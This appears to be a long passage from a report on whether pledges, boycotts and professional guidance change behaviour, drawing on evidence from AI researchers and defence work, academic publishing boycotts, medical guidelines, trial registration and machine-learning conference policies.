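In 2026, Google employees faced a similar choice. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the company's AI deal with the Pentagon from the inside, then leaving. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over current military contracts. These departures show that some people give up a job over military work, but comparing them with the survey answers would require knowing how many colleagues objected and stayed.

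Some people cannot act on their objections because they do not know who is funding their work. Only 17% of CSET's respondents said they always knew the source of a project's funding. Just over half said they had ever worked for an organisation with Defense Department contracts, and most of those were referring to a past job. Yet according to contract records, 63% of respondents worked at the time for a company that had held such a contract at some point since 2015. Some of the contracts may have ended before the respondents joined, but many employees probably did not know about them.

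### Students choosing an employer

Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, compared the stated concerns of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States with their job applications. Respondents ranked six job-search considerations, with 1 as the most important. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.3, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.0. About 65% of respondents had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The ranking suggests that ethics seldom decides where students apply, but it cannot show how much salary a student would give up to avoid a particular company.

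The researchers also asked about five specific concerns, including military work, privacy and harm to the environment. For each, students chose one of four statements, from "not a concern" to a refusal to apply to any company involved. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 48% had no concern about military use of their work, and 30% chose one of the two strongest statements.

Some students had applied to a company connected to an issue they had said concerned them. The researchers showed them examples of the company's conduct and asked whether they had known about it. The share who had known at least some of it ranged from 43% on the environment to 83% on mental health, though each group had only 12 to 17 people. Ignorance therefore explains some of the applications, but not most of them. After seeing the examples, only 55% said they were less likely to apply.

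About a fifth of the students who would not change their minds said the prestige and salary outweighed their concerns. Similar numbers said it depended on the role, or that all large companies do such things. One student wrote, "More money (and to an extent, prestige) means further compromised morals." Others put the responsibility on managers or legislators, or argued that the company would hire someone else, which is the replacement problem again. A student who believes that argument has little reason to refuse alone. Canadians more often said they were desperate for any job, while Americans more often mentioned pay and career progress.

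Not all of these students were inconsistent, because the two middle statements on the scale allowed them to object to certain teams and still apply to the rest of the company. But students listed their applications before stating their concerns, so some may have played down a concern to match what they had already done. The sample is also small, and a student who applies for a job may not take it.

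All the respondents attended institutions that taught some AI ethics. The study has no comparison group without such teaching, so it cannot show that the courses failed. But Abdalla and colleagues examined ethics syllabuses from the six institutions with the most respondents and found only one that treated students as people with moral responsibilities in their future jobs. Teaching a code may have little effect on job choices if the course never discusses them.

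### What people think their colleagues believe

Abdalla and colleagues also asked respondents about other graduates' views, and concluded that students underestimate how much their peers care. On military work, 30% of respondents were concerned, but the researchers report that respondents estimated the figure for the field at only 17%. If students do underestimate their peers' concern, a public letter could correct this pluralistic ignorance.

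The survey question does not support that reading, because it asked which statement best described the views of most job-seeking graduates. The 17% is therefore the share of respondents who thought a typical graduate was concerned. If 30% of graduates are concerned, a typical graduate is not, and the other 83% of respondents were right. The largest gap in the study, on privacy, has the same problem. Strong concern was reported by 22% of respondents and attributed to most graduates by 1%, but most graduates did not have it.

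The answers on mental health and the environment are better evidence of a misunderstanding, because a sizeable minority of students seemed to think their peers were more indifferent than they actually were. Only 26% of students had no concern about working for a company that harms people's mental health, but 43% thought "not a concern" described most graduates. For environmental harm, the figures were 21% and 37%. A clearer test would ask students to guess how many graduates out of 100 would refuse to apply, then compare the guesses with the actual number.

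Publishing the true count would not always encourage restraint. A student who thinks hardly anyone objects to military work may be encouraged to learn that 30% do, but one who had assumed half the field objected would learn that the objectors are a smaller group. CSET's respondents tended to say that their colleagues agreed on the implications of their work, although the sample was divided about defence projects. Some may have worked among like-minded people, and others may have assumed agreement that did not exist.

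### Surveys taken after a statement

Zhang and colleagues' survey, conducted four years after the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, found that 58% of respondents strongly opposed work on such weapons. Without a comparable figure from before July 2015, the survey cannot show whether the letter changed researchers' opinions or only reflected them. Researchers may have signed the letter because they already opposed the weapons, and the 2018 dispute over Maven may have changed more minds than the letter did.

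In 2016, 47% of AI researchers in a survey wanted AI safety to have more priority, compared with 68% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents in a similar survey in 2019. The two figures are not directly comparable because the definition of AI safety changed. The 2016 definition excluded work aimed mainly at making AI more capable, while the 2019 definition included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operators' intentions. Some of the 21-point rise may be due to this broader wording.

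Asking people directly whether a statement changed their minds has a different weakness, which is that they may not have known about the statement before they were asked. The Defense Department adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and CSET asked about them within a few months. Two thirds of respondents were not at all familiar with the principles, so their answers could only be first reactions to a document they had just been offered. Over half said the principles made no difference to their willingness to work on the department's projects, and almost all the rest said they were now more willing. If those answers are accurate, a statement of ethical limits can also help recruit people for the work it is meant to limit.

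Zhang and colleagues' respondents rated scientific associations among the most trustworthy bodies to shape AI, at above 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, while those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. Researchers would therefore probably give a society's statement a fair hearing, but these ratings don't show whether it would change their views. A society could test this by surveying a sample of its members before it publishes a statement and again afterwards with the same questions. If it also sent the statement to a random half of the sample before the others, it could separate the effect of the text from that of the news.

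## Whether researchers who sign a boycott keep to it

Anyone can check whether the signers of a publishing boycott kept their promise, because their names are public and so are the date and journal of every paper they publish afterwards. Few people have tried, though. With surveys, it is usually hard to find out whether researchers later did what they said they would do.

### The Public Library of Science letter

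In late 2000 the biomedical researchers Harold Varmus, Patrick Brown and Michael Eisen circulated an open letter under the name Public Library of Science (PLOS). It urged publishers to release papers through free archives such as PubMed Central, which the US National Institutes of Health had just opened. Signers promised that from September 2001 they would write for, edit, review for and personally subscribe to only those journals that made their papers free within six months. Nearly 34,000 scientists from 180 countries signed, according to PLOS's *Open Letter*.

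In *The Art and Politics of Science*, Varmus recalls that fewer than 100 of roughly 6,000 biomedical journals agreed to the boycott's demands within the year. Signers who kept strictly to their promise therefore had to avoid more than 98% of the journals in the field, including most of the prestigious ones. Varmus writes that only a few of the most committed signers did so. Even the organisers struggled, because their students and collaborators wanted to publish joint papers in journals that had not complied.

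This admission is one organiser's recollection, not a count, but it is fairly credible because organisers have more reason to exaggerate their supporters' commitment than to play it down.

Researchers kept signing after the September deadline for acting on the promise. Russo's *New Adventures in Science Publishing* reported a little over 28,000 signatures after that deadline, when few journals had complied. Several thousand people therefore seem to have signed after it was clear how much the promise would demand.

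Michael Eisen had hoped that economic pressure would move publishers after goodwill had failed to. Harnad (2001), another advocate of free access, replied by email that too few authors would give up their preferred journals. Publishers could reach the same conclusion. The fewer journals complied, the more of them signers had to give up, so a publisher who doubted their resolve could refuse to comply and wait for them to return.

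By PLOS's own account, little changed until 2003, when it became a publisher itself with a $9 million foundation grant. Its journals charged authors instead of readers. In *Why PLoS Became a Publisher*, Brown, Eisen and Varmus (2003) acknowledged that scientists who believed in free access still faced a "difficult dilemma", because publishing in a new journal could not help their careers as much as publishing in an established one. Yet within about five years, *PLoS Biology* was receiving more than 200 manuscripts a month.

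The letter contributed to this, since the publisher grew out of the campaign. But the founders succeeded by giving scientists a new place to publish, not by holding them to what they had signed. Only about 5% of the field's journals were taking part in PubMed Central by mid-2007. Varmus attributes the dramatic change after that to Congress, which required NIH-funded authors to deposit their papers.

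### The Elsevier boycott

The best record of signers' conduct comes from the Cost of Knowledge, a campaign against the publisher Elsevier that followed a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Its supporters objected to Elsevier's prices, its sale of journals in large bundles and its efforts to restrict the free exchange of papers. Signers could promise not to publish in Elsevier journals, not to referee for them and not to do editorial work. By 2016 nearly 16,000 people had signed, and more than 80% of them had promised not to publish.

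In *On the Cost of Knowledge*, Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016) checked whether signers had kept to the boycott. They searched publication databases and personal websites for what about 500 signers in chemistry and about 500 in psychology had published since signing.

| What the signers had done since | Share |
|---|---|
| Could not be identified | 21% |
| Had published nothing, as far as the researchers could tell | 19% |
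| Had published with Elsevier | 23% |
| Had published only with others | 37% |

People who published nothing had no opportunity to break the promise, so Heyman and colleagues left them out, along with those they could not identify. The remaining 60% of the sample consists of 23% who broke the promise and 37% who kept it, which gives a broken-promise rate of 38% (23/60). Later authors have sometimes misread this figure. For example, *No Deal* (Fraser, Hobert and colleagues, 2021) describes it as 38% of those who made the commitment, but it is 38% of those known to have published since.

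The rate could be as low as 28% if all the unidentified signers published only with other publishers, or as high as 54% if they all published with Elsevier.

Heyman and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 38%. Some signers may not have known that Elsevier owned Cell Press, the publisher of *Cell* and *Neuron*. Others may have thought that a free-to-read Elsevier article did not count. Many did not choose the journal, because that decision usually falls to the first or last author. Signers were in neither position for 65% of their authorships in Elsevier journals in chemistry and 46% in psychology.

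If these percentages hold for people as well as for authorships, roughly 10% of the chemists and 9% of the psychologists broke the promise on a paper they led, meaning one where they were the sole, first or last author. Nearly all of the difference between the 29% of chemists and the 17% of psychologists who published in Elsevier journals therefore comes from papers that someone else led. If only papers the signer led are counted, the overall rate of broken promises among signers who published would fall from 38% to about 16%. The 16% is probably too low, since someone with several Elsevier papers is likely to have led at least one. Still, a promise limited to papers the signer leads would have been much easier to keep, and a few signers did qualify theirs in this way.

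Other problems with the data make the signers look more faithful than they were. The study covers four years at most and misses papers that Elsevier journals rejected or were still reviewing. When a paper's submission date was missing, the researchers decided in the signer's favor. The study also covers only one of the three promises. Refereeing is usually anonymous, so a signer could have kept reviewing for Elsevier without anyone outside the journal noticing.

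### What would the signers have done anyway?

Heyman and colleagues did not compare signatories with similar researchers who had not signed, so it is unclear from the 38% whether the boycott changed anything. Fraser and colleagues provide a rough baseline for how often researchers normally publish with Elsevier. They found that in 2015 it published 25.3% of articles led by researchers at about 200 German institutions. If each paper had a one-in-four chance of going to Elsevier, a researcher with two papers would have a 44% chance of publishing at least one there, and a researcher with five would have a 76% chance.

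Many academics publish more than two papers in four years, so the signers may well have used Elsevier less than their colleagues did. The comparison is crude, because Elsevier's share varies widely between disciplines and one person's papers tend to go to the same journals. Even if signers did use Elsevier less, the boycott may not be the reason, since people who already avoided Elsevier had the least to lose by signing.

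A simple study could test this by matching each signer with a non-signer in the same field, at the same career stage and with the same share of their papers in Elsevier journals before 2012, then following both. If the signers' share fell further, the promise or the campaign around it probably had some effect.

Even perfect compliance might not have changed Elsevier's behavior. Heyman and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 signers across all fields were clearly keeping the promise, and they call this "a drop in the ocean" of publishing scientists. They also describe a social dilemma in which each researcher does best by publishing in a prestigious Elsevier journal while everyone else boycotts it. In 2012, Elsevier did withdraw its support for the Research Works Act, a US bill to restrict open access, but that was too early for lost submissions to have hurt its journals. Bad publicity is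 the more likely cause, and it depends more on how many people sign than on how many comply.

### When universities gave up their subscriptions

Universities have more bargaining power than individual signers. In 2015 the Dutch universities' association asked editors of Elsevier journals to resign, and it soon reached an agreement on open access, though critics thought the terms were poor. In Germany about 200 institutions let their Elsevier contracts lapse, and most of their researchers lost access to new issues in July 2018. The researchers could still publish in the journals.

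Fraser and colleagues tracked about 410,000 articles from these institutions between 2012 and 2020. Elsevier's share fell from 25.3% in 2015 to 20.6% in 2020, or about 1,000 articles a year. The decline began before the cut-off, but the largest annual drops, of 1.1 and 1.6 percentage points, came in the two years after it. Rival publishers Wiley and Springer Nature had signed agreements that made German authors' articles free to read, which gave authors another reason to switch. Elsevier lost share faster after the cut-off than before it in only 10 of 22 disciplines, so the cut-off probably explains only part of the decline.

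Here, too, researchers did less than they said they would. In a survey of 384 medical researchers at the University of Münster, 29% said they would no longer write or review for Elsevier. Across all the institutions, Elsevier's share after 2018 fell by about 12% of its previous level. The two figures cover different groups, and publication delays would hide some of the change, but the gap is in the direction the Elsevier boycott would suggest.

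### Machine learning builds its own journal

By 2001, editors of the journal *Machine Learning* had asked its publisher, Kluwer, for lower prices and free online papers. Kluwer cut the price for individuals to $120 but kept the institutional price at $1,050 and the papers behind a subscription. In October 2001, forty editors announced their resignations in a public letter. *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR* (Jordan, 2001) lists their names, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

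The replacement journal already existed, as Leslie Kaelbling, one of the editors, had founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) in 2000. Its papers were free online from the day of acceptance, and MIT Press sold a printed edition. According to the Free Online Scholarship Newsletter's *Journal editors resign to protest publisher's policies* (2001), Kaelbling invited the other editors to join without asking them to leave the old journal, and the resignations came over nine months. The editors used the letter to publicise what they had already done and to tell hiring committees that the field's leading researchers supported a journal with no citation record.

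The editors who resigned had little opportunity to break their word, because they resigned before announcing it. But about a third of the board stayed, according to the newsletter's *Follow-up on journal editor resignations* (2001), and some people edited both journals.

Kluwer also made concessions, letting authors post papers on their own websites and making accepted papers free until they appeared in print. In *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation*, Holte (2001), the executive editor of *Machine Learning*, wrote that the improvements had come in the previous twelve months, but the newsletter reports that Kluwer told him of the new policy only three days after the letter. Kaelbling said that if Kluwer had changed its policy earlier, there would have been no need to resign or to start JMLR.

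JMLR published 11 papers in its first year, when *Machine Learning* was publishing about 50 a year. But in its first year in the rankings, JMLR had the highest impact factor, a measure of citations per paper, of any AI journal. By 2012 it ranked eighth of 108 and *Machine Learning* ranked 33rd, according to the blog post *an efficient journal* (2012). A decade later JMLR was publishing more than 250 papers a year (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022). The editors' reputations probably mattered more than their letter, since authors could now send work to the same people at a free journal.

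### The boycott of Nature Machine Intelligence

In 2018 Springer Nature announced a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in a field where nearly all the main outlets were free to authors and readers. Thomas Dietterich, one of the forty editors of 2001, started a petition whose signers promised not to submit to the new journal, review for it or edit it. Retraction Watch reported that the petition had 2,160 signatures within three days. *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (Price, 2018) quotes an article in Science that reported about 3,000 by mid-May.

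Some signers worried that the Nature name would draw researchers away from free journals. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, told Times Higher Education (*Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field*, 2018) that Nature had an outsized role in career decisions in other fields. The publisher replied that spreading a selective journal's costs among many readers was fairer than charging a few authors.

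Dietterich hoped that Springer Nature would either make the journal free or decide that it was not viable, but neither happened. The journal publishes about 152 articles a year, of which about 28% are open access, and ranks sixth of 570 titles in artificial intelligence, according to LetPub, a site that compiles journal statistics. In the latest year counted, its papers from the previous two years received an average of 21 citations each, according to Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile*.

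The journal could have succeeded even if every signer kept their promise. A journal of this size can find enough papers without them, and it sought work from several disciplines, including many where publishing in a subscription journal is normal. The free outlets survived too, but JMLR was already well established, so its survival is weak evidence that the boycott protected it.

There appears to be no published study of what the signers did next, although one would be easier to do than the Elsevier study. The signatures are public, and the journal has probably published only about a thousand articles. A researcher could match the signers to the journal's authors, record who led each paper and do the same for comparable people who did not sign. The journal's list of editors would show whether signers kept their promise not to edit, but the researcher would have to ask them whether they had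 reviewed for it.

Most AI researchers would never have published in the boycotted journal anyway, so it is especially important to compare signers with similar researchers who did not sign. If 2% of the 3,000 signers have published there, compared with 3% of similar non-signers, then 98% kept the promise, but the promise changed what only about 30 people did.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* was new, so nobody can compare signers' use of it before and after 2018. But the petition named only that journal, so signers were free to publish in other Nature titles. If they publish in those as often as non-signers do, but seldom in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the promise is a likely reason. If they avoid all Nature titles, they probably disliked such journals before they signed. The 23 DeepMind researchers who signed, according to The Register's *AI boffins rebel against closed-access academic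 journal* (2018), would be especially useful to follow, because DeepMind had published its AlphaGo results in Nature and a Nature journal was therefore a realistic option for them.

### What makes a boycott easy to keep

| Boycott | What keeping it cost | Could outsiders see a breach? | Substitute | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLOS letter | Over 98% of biomedical journals | Papers yes, reviews no | Very few journals until 2003 | Few kept it, according to Varmus |
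| Elsevier | One large publisher's journals | Papers yes, reviews no | Other publishers' journals | 38% of publishing signers broke it |
| *Machine Learning* | An editor's post | Yes, immediately | JMLR, already open | Forty resigned |
| *Nature Machine Intelligence* | One new journal | Papers yes, reviews no | JMLR and free conferences | Unknown |

How much signers had to give up and the lack of a substitute seem to explain most of the difference between the PLOS and Elsevier boycotts, since a breach was equally visible in both. These two factors are hard to separate, because signers give up less when they have a good substitute. The comparison is also tentative because the evidence on the PLOS letter is much weaker.

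Breaches of the Elsevier pledge were publicly visible, but this probably did little to deter signers because nobody was watching. Three psychologists identified breaches four years later, after a laborious search, and published percentages without naming anyone. Signers therefore had little reason to expect the disapproval that helps to sustain a norm. A website that automatically listed each signer's new papers would test whether being watched makes a difference.

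People who sign the same boycott also give up different amounts by keeping to it. A professor with a permanent post can give up a prestigious journal more easily than a student who needs a first job. Times Higher Education's *‘Hypocritical’ journal walkout ‘left junior researchers in lurch’* describes research on a later protest at a management journal, in which organisers encouraged early-career researchers to withdraw their papers. Mustafa Ozbilgin, who worked on the research, said that many of them still had no job nine months later, while the professors behind the protest gained admiration at little risk. Physicists who refused missile-defence money in the 1980s gave up possible funding, and AI researchers who followed the 2026 call to boycott NeurIPS would miss one of their field's main conferences. Such funding and conferences are harder to replace than a single new journal.

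Even when everyone who promises to leave a journal does so, the publisher can replace them. The whole editorial board of Elsevier's linguistics journal *Lingua* resigned in 2015 and founded a rival, *Glossa*, and the board of the *Journal of Informetrics* did much the same in 2019. Elsevier appointed new editors to both journals and kept publishing them.

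## Medicine, where the effects of statements have been counted

Heyman and colleagues had to piece together what boycott signers had published, but medicine has better records of what practitioners do. Hospitals record operations and insurers record the tests they pay for, regardless of what professional societies advise. Public registries also list clinical trials. Researchers can therefore compare a recommendation with both what practitioners did afterwards and what they say they did.

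### The Canadian statement on caesarean sections

In June 1986 a national consensus conference in Canada released a statement recommending fewer caesarean sections. *Obstetrical attitudes and practices before and after the Canadian consensus conference statement*, by Pierre, Vayda and colleagues, describes research in Ontario that combined surveys of obstetricians and hospital administrators with hospital records. Jonathan Lomas and others in the group published the main comparison in 1989.

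Between 87% and 94% of obstetricians knew of the statement, and 82.5% to 85% agreed with it. A third of the hospitals and obstetricians said they had changed their practice because of it. Obstetricians reported a caesarean rate of 72.2% before the statement and 61.1% afterwards among women who had already had a caesarean.

The hospital records hardly supported this. Actual caesarean rates were 15% to 49% higher than the rates obstetricians reported, and the earlier upward trend changed only slightly. If the 15% gap applied to women with a previous caesarean, their actual rate was about 70%, not the reported 61.1%. From the surveys alone, a reader would have concluded that the statement lowered the rate by 11 percentage points.

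Obstetricians' attitudes already matched the recommendations before the conference released them, so the statement could change few minds. Many obstetricians also understood the recommendations poorly, and only 67% of obstetricians' answers about the content were correct. The statement was widely known but had little effect, so making the ACM code better known may not achieve much by itself.

Lomas and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 76 physicians in 16 community hospitals. The control group received one mailing of the guideline and a short letter urging them to follow it, according to *Clinician-centred interventions to increase vaginal birth after caesarean section (VBAC)*. Professional societies often do little more than this. Some of the other physicians received audits of their own cases, and the rest learned about the guideline from an influential local colleague.

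After two years, the audited physicians had done no better than the control group. Where a local colleague had taught the physicians, the share of women with a previous caesarean who attempted labour was 46% higher, and the share who gave birth vaginally was 85% higher. The trial was small, and the effect of the teaching cannot be separated from the teacher's influence. But the result fits Bicchieri's account of norms, since a respected colleague at the same hospital can change what doctors expect each other to approve of.

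### Choosing Wisely

In 2012 the ABIM Foundation, a charity connected to the American Board of Internal Medicine, asked medical specialty societies to name tests and treatments that their members used too often. The ABIM Foundation's *Choosing Wisely* reports that the campaign grew from nine societies and 45 recommendations to more than 80 societies and 700 recommendations by 2023. The foundation describes the campaign's impact mostly by its reach, such as mentions in thousands of media articles.

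Alan Rosenberg and colleagues at the insurer Anthem checked seven of the first recommendations against claims up to the third quarter of 2013. Science-Based Medicine's *Choosing Wisely changing medical practice is hard* gives the results.

| Service that the societies advised against | Change in use |
|---|---|
| Scans for uncomplicated headache | Down 10.1% |
| Heart imaging for patients with no history of heart conditions | Down 10.2% |
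| Antibiotics for acute sinusitis | Slightly down |
| Routine chest X-rays before surgery | Stable |
| Scans for uncomplicated low back pain | Stable |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients with certain chronic conditions | Up 12.5% |
| Tests for human papillomavirus (HPV) in women under 30 | Up 25% |

The two clear declines are small in absolute terms, because few of these patients had scans to begin with. For every 100 patients, there were 1.5 fewer headache scans and 1.1 fewer heart scans. The data began in 2010 or 2011, before the societies published their lists, so these declines may be part of trends that started earlier. The increases may not be due to the lists either, since HPV tests were becoming more widely available at the time. Claims data also miss some of the symptoms that could justify a test.

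Later studies also found small changes. Among patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, the share who received any low-value service fell by only 2.7% between 2014 and 2018, according to the Lown Institute's *What have we learned after ten years of “Choosing Wisely”?*. About a third still received at least one.

The use of chest X-rays for bronchiolitis, a lung infection, fell much further in 36 American children's hospitals, by 31.5% between 2008 and 2017. But *Choosing Wisely in pediatric healthcare* describes a steady decline over the whole period, and the relevant list came out only in 2013, so the list may have reflected a change already under way more than it caused one.

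Doctors probably already had the information. The Incidental Economist's *I don’t want to be right about Choosing Wisely* argues that it would be hard to find a physician who did not know that doctors overuse antibiotics for sinusitis. Yet more than 80% of the sinusitis patients in Anthem's data received them. Many American hospitals also earn money from each scan, which gives them a reason to ignore the advice. Daniel Wolfson, the foundation's executive vice president, accepted that recommendations alone do not necessarily change behaviour. He told Medical Economics, in *Choosing Wisely showing mixed results*, that the campaign aimed to change attitudes and encourage conversations between doctors and patients.

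Personal promises by clinicians seem to reduce low-value care. Jeffrey Kullgren and colleagues ran a cluster randomised trial, which assigns whole groups instead of individuals. Primary care clinicians in the trial committed in writing to follow Choosing Wisely recommendations. The odds that an older patient received a low-value service fell by 21% (95% interval 3% to 35%), according to Awesome Capital's *Choosing Wisely advice may protect* (2024). Patients received such care in 20.5% of the months without the commitment and 16.0% of the months with it. The effect was modest, as with honesty oaths, but this trial measured the care of real patients instead of behaviour in a short game.

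### A condition for publication

Registering a clinical trial means listing it in a public database, ideally before the first patient joins. This makes it harder to hide a trial with disappointing results, or to measure ten outcomes and then claim the one that improved was the main outcome all along.

*The ICMJE and URM* reports that people had argued in medical journals for more than thirty years about the need to publish all trials. A US law already required the registration of many trials for serious diseases. But by mid-2004 the pharmaceutical industry had registered only 66% of the trials it was required to register, compared with 95% for the National Institutes of Health, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*.

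In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a group of editors from leading journals, announced that its members would stop considering unregistered trials for publication. Trials that began on or after 1 July 2005 had to register before enrolling patients, and those already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* that the number of studies registered at the main American registry rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714, between 20 May and 11 October. Most were trials of a treatment or other intervention, and these increased very unevenly.

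| Who registered the trial | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

Federal agencies, which were already registering most of their trials, registered only 13% more. Registrations by universities and foundations, which had been few, rose almost eighteenfold. Registered company studies outside the scope of the US law rose from 77 to 1,348, an increase the law cannot explain.

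Scandals over undisclosed safety problems with the drugs Vioxx and Paxil had also made the public care about registration, as Zarin acknowledged in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*. But Zarin said that the surge in registrations began only with the editors' announcement. The timing supports this, because public anger over two drugs would not have produced a peak at the editors' deadline in two countries. Weekly registrations jumped around the deadline, 13 September, and a Japanese registry also peaked that month, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*.

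Some of the jump was a backlog of trials that had already started. In Japan, registrations then dropped below 40 a month for about two and a half years. But the American registry kept growing, and it held 36,249 trials by the time of Zarin, Ide and colleagues' *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (2007). That implies at least 700 new registrations a month after October 2005, compared with an average of 200 to 250 a month from launch in 2000 to May 2005. The editors' rule therefore seems to have had a lasting effect, although registrations might have grown somewhat without it.

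### Registered late, or never reported

A registered trial's entry can lack the information readers need. Companies left the main outcome blank for 24% of the trials they registered between May and October 2005. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues also reviewed 657 completed entries from the ten largest drug companies, and only 31% named both a specific measure and when the researchers would take it. An entry such as "tolerability" lets researchers choose a favourable measure later.

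Registering a trial late defeats much of the purpose, because researchers may already have seen some results. In *When are clinical trials registered?* (2016), Harriman and Patel examined 108 trials that one group of journals published in 2013 and found that only 31% had been registered before they began. Practice has improved since. Malički, Nachev and colleagues found in *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) that, among trials affiliated with seven California universities, the share registered on time rose from 52% of those completed in 2014 to 71% of those completed in 2017.

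Researchers who miss the registration deadline can often still publish in a good journal. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials that broke the registration rule and were submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021. Most had registered late, typically by about six months, and 23 had not registered at all. Journals eventually published 155 of the 176 trials (88%), and 62% of those appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the published papers openly acknowledged the late or missing registration.

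The BMJ later began asking authors whether they had registered their trials in advance. Of 72 authors who had registered late and answered the question, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood it, since US law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient enrols. Blanco and colleagues selected trials that had broken the rule, so their figures show that violators face little risk, but not how common violations are. The ICMJE has no way to check whether journals apply its rule, and in April 2025 it stopped publishing its list of journals that claimed to do so because of concerns about the list's accuracy.

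The rule has even less effect on researchers who never try to publish, because a journal cannot reject a paper that nobody has submitted. Of the 1,091 California trials, 19% had reported no results in any form five years after completion.

Legal duties appear to work better here. Malički and colleagues report that 46% of the California trials had posted summary results in the registry, compared with 77% of trials under US reporting mandates, even though the authorities rarely if ever fined anyone. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of trials of one class of diabetes drugs, reports that 110 of the 124 trials with a legal duty to post results had done so, compared with 177 of the other 687. Trials under a legal duty differ from other trials in many ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap. But researchers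 could count the missing results only because the trials were registered.

### Why the editors' rule did more than the advice

Practice changed much more in the five months after the editors' rule than in the years after the caesarean statement or Choosing Wisely. The threat of rejection probably explains part of the difference. Trial registration is also much easier to change, because a researcher registers each trial once and anyone can look it up. Doctors must repeatedly decide whether to order scans, often with a worried patient in the room, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether a scan was justified.

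Compliance with the rule seems to depend partly on how easily editors can check it. An editor can quickly see whether a trial is registered, but has to compare two dates to find out whether it was registered in time. Among the 176 trials in the BMJ study, late registration was about six times as common as no registration.

The leading journals also acted together, which left authors with fewer prestigious alternatives. A journal that enforces the rule more strictly than others mostly sends authors elsewhere. Half of the published trials in the BMJ study appeared within a year of being submitted to that journal.

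### What would carry over to computing

Leading machine-learning conferences have similar power over researchers' careers, and some already require checklists. If several of them adopted the same condition, authors would have few good ways to avoid it. The best conditions would require acts that leave a dated public record, such as publishing the plan for an evaluation before running it.

Checking whether a study was registered before it began would be harder in computing than in medicine. A clinical trial starts when its first patient enrols, and the researchers usually report that date. A computing team can run an experiment privately many times, register the version that worked and then run it once more. Conferences also have less influence over deployment, since a company can release an AI product without publishing a paper about it.

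Everyday conduct would be even harder to measure, because there is no equivalent of hospital records for programmers' decisions inside companies. If ACM advised members to collect less personal data, researchers would probably have to ask members whether they had done so, and the Ontario surveys show how misleading such answers can be. A society could test whether its advice worked by choosing a practice that is visible in public code and counting how often it appears before and after the advice is published.

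## Rules set by computing conferences and journals

Conferences have more power over researchers in computing than in most sciences, because a conference paper is often the final publication of the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that leading conferences review full papers and often have at least as much prestige as journals. Conference decisions therefore affect careers and funding. ICML received 24,661 papers in 2026 and accepted 27% of them.

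ICML also depends on its authors to review each other's work. Each paper must have a nominated reviewer, normally one of its authors. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that reviewers who failed in their duties could have all their own papers rejected. If a paper is involved in an abuse such as collusion, ICML may reject every paper by any of its authors, including authors who knew nothing about the abuse. A conference's chairs can reject hundreds of papers in one review cycle, while expelling a single ACM member takes a vote of the society's Council.

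### Code sharing at NeurIPS

Most machine-learning experiments consist of running a program, so other researchers can check a result much more easily if they have the code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme that NeurIPS started in 2019 to make results easier to reproduce. Authors had to complete a checklist about their methods, and volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers. NeurIPS also expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that tested a new algorithm.

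| Conference | Policy on code | Submissions with code | Accepted papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose by more than 24 percentage points in a year, even though sharing remained voluntary. It is unclear how much of the rise was due to the policy. Code sharing may already have been increasing across the field, since ICML had reached 67% a few months earlier. But ICML had encouraged authors to share code and told them it would count in its decisions, so its figure doesn't show what would have happened without any policy. Rates from several earlier years, or from a conference that did not change its rules, would help separate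 the policy's effect from the trend.

More code does not necessarily mean better research, and Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. Reviewers reported having code in 5,298 cases, but looked at it in only 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315. They confirmed that code was supplied for only 71.5% of the papers whose authors said they had submitted it, though some reviewers may have missed it. The programme's main benefit may have been to later researchers who wanted to build on the work, which the reviewers' answers would not show.

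Conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, introduced a similar checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses and found that papers reported more details of their experiments after the checklist began. Authors claimed to release their code for only 46% of submissions. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers have more to report, but it also gives authors a reason to answer "yes" even when that is untrue.

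### Statements of broader impact

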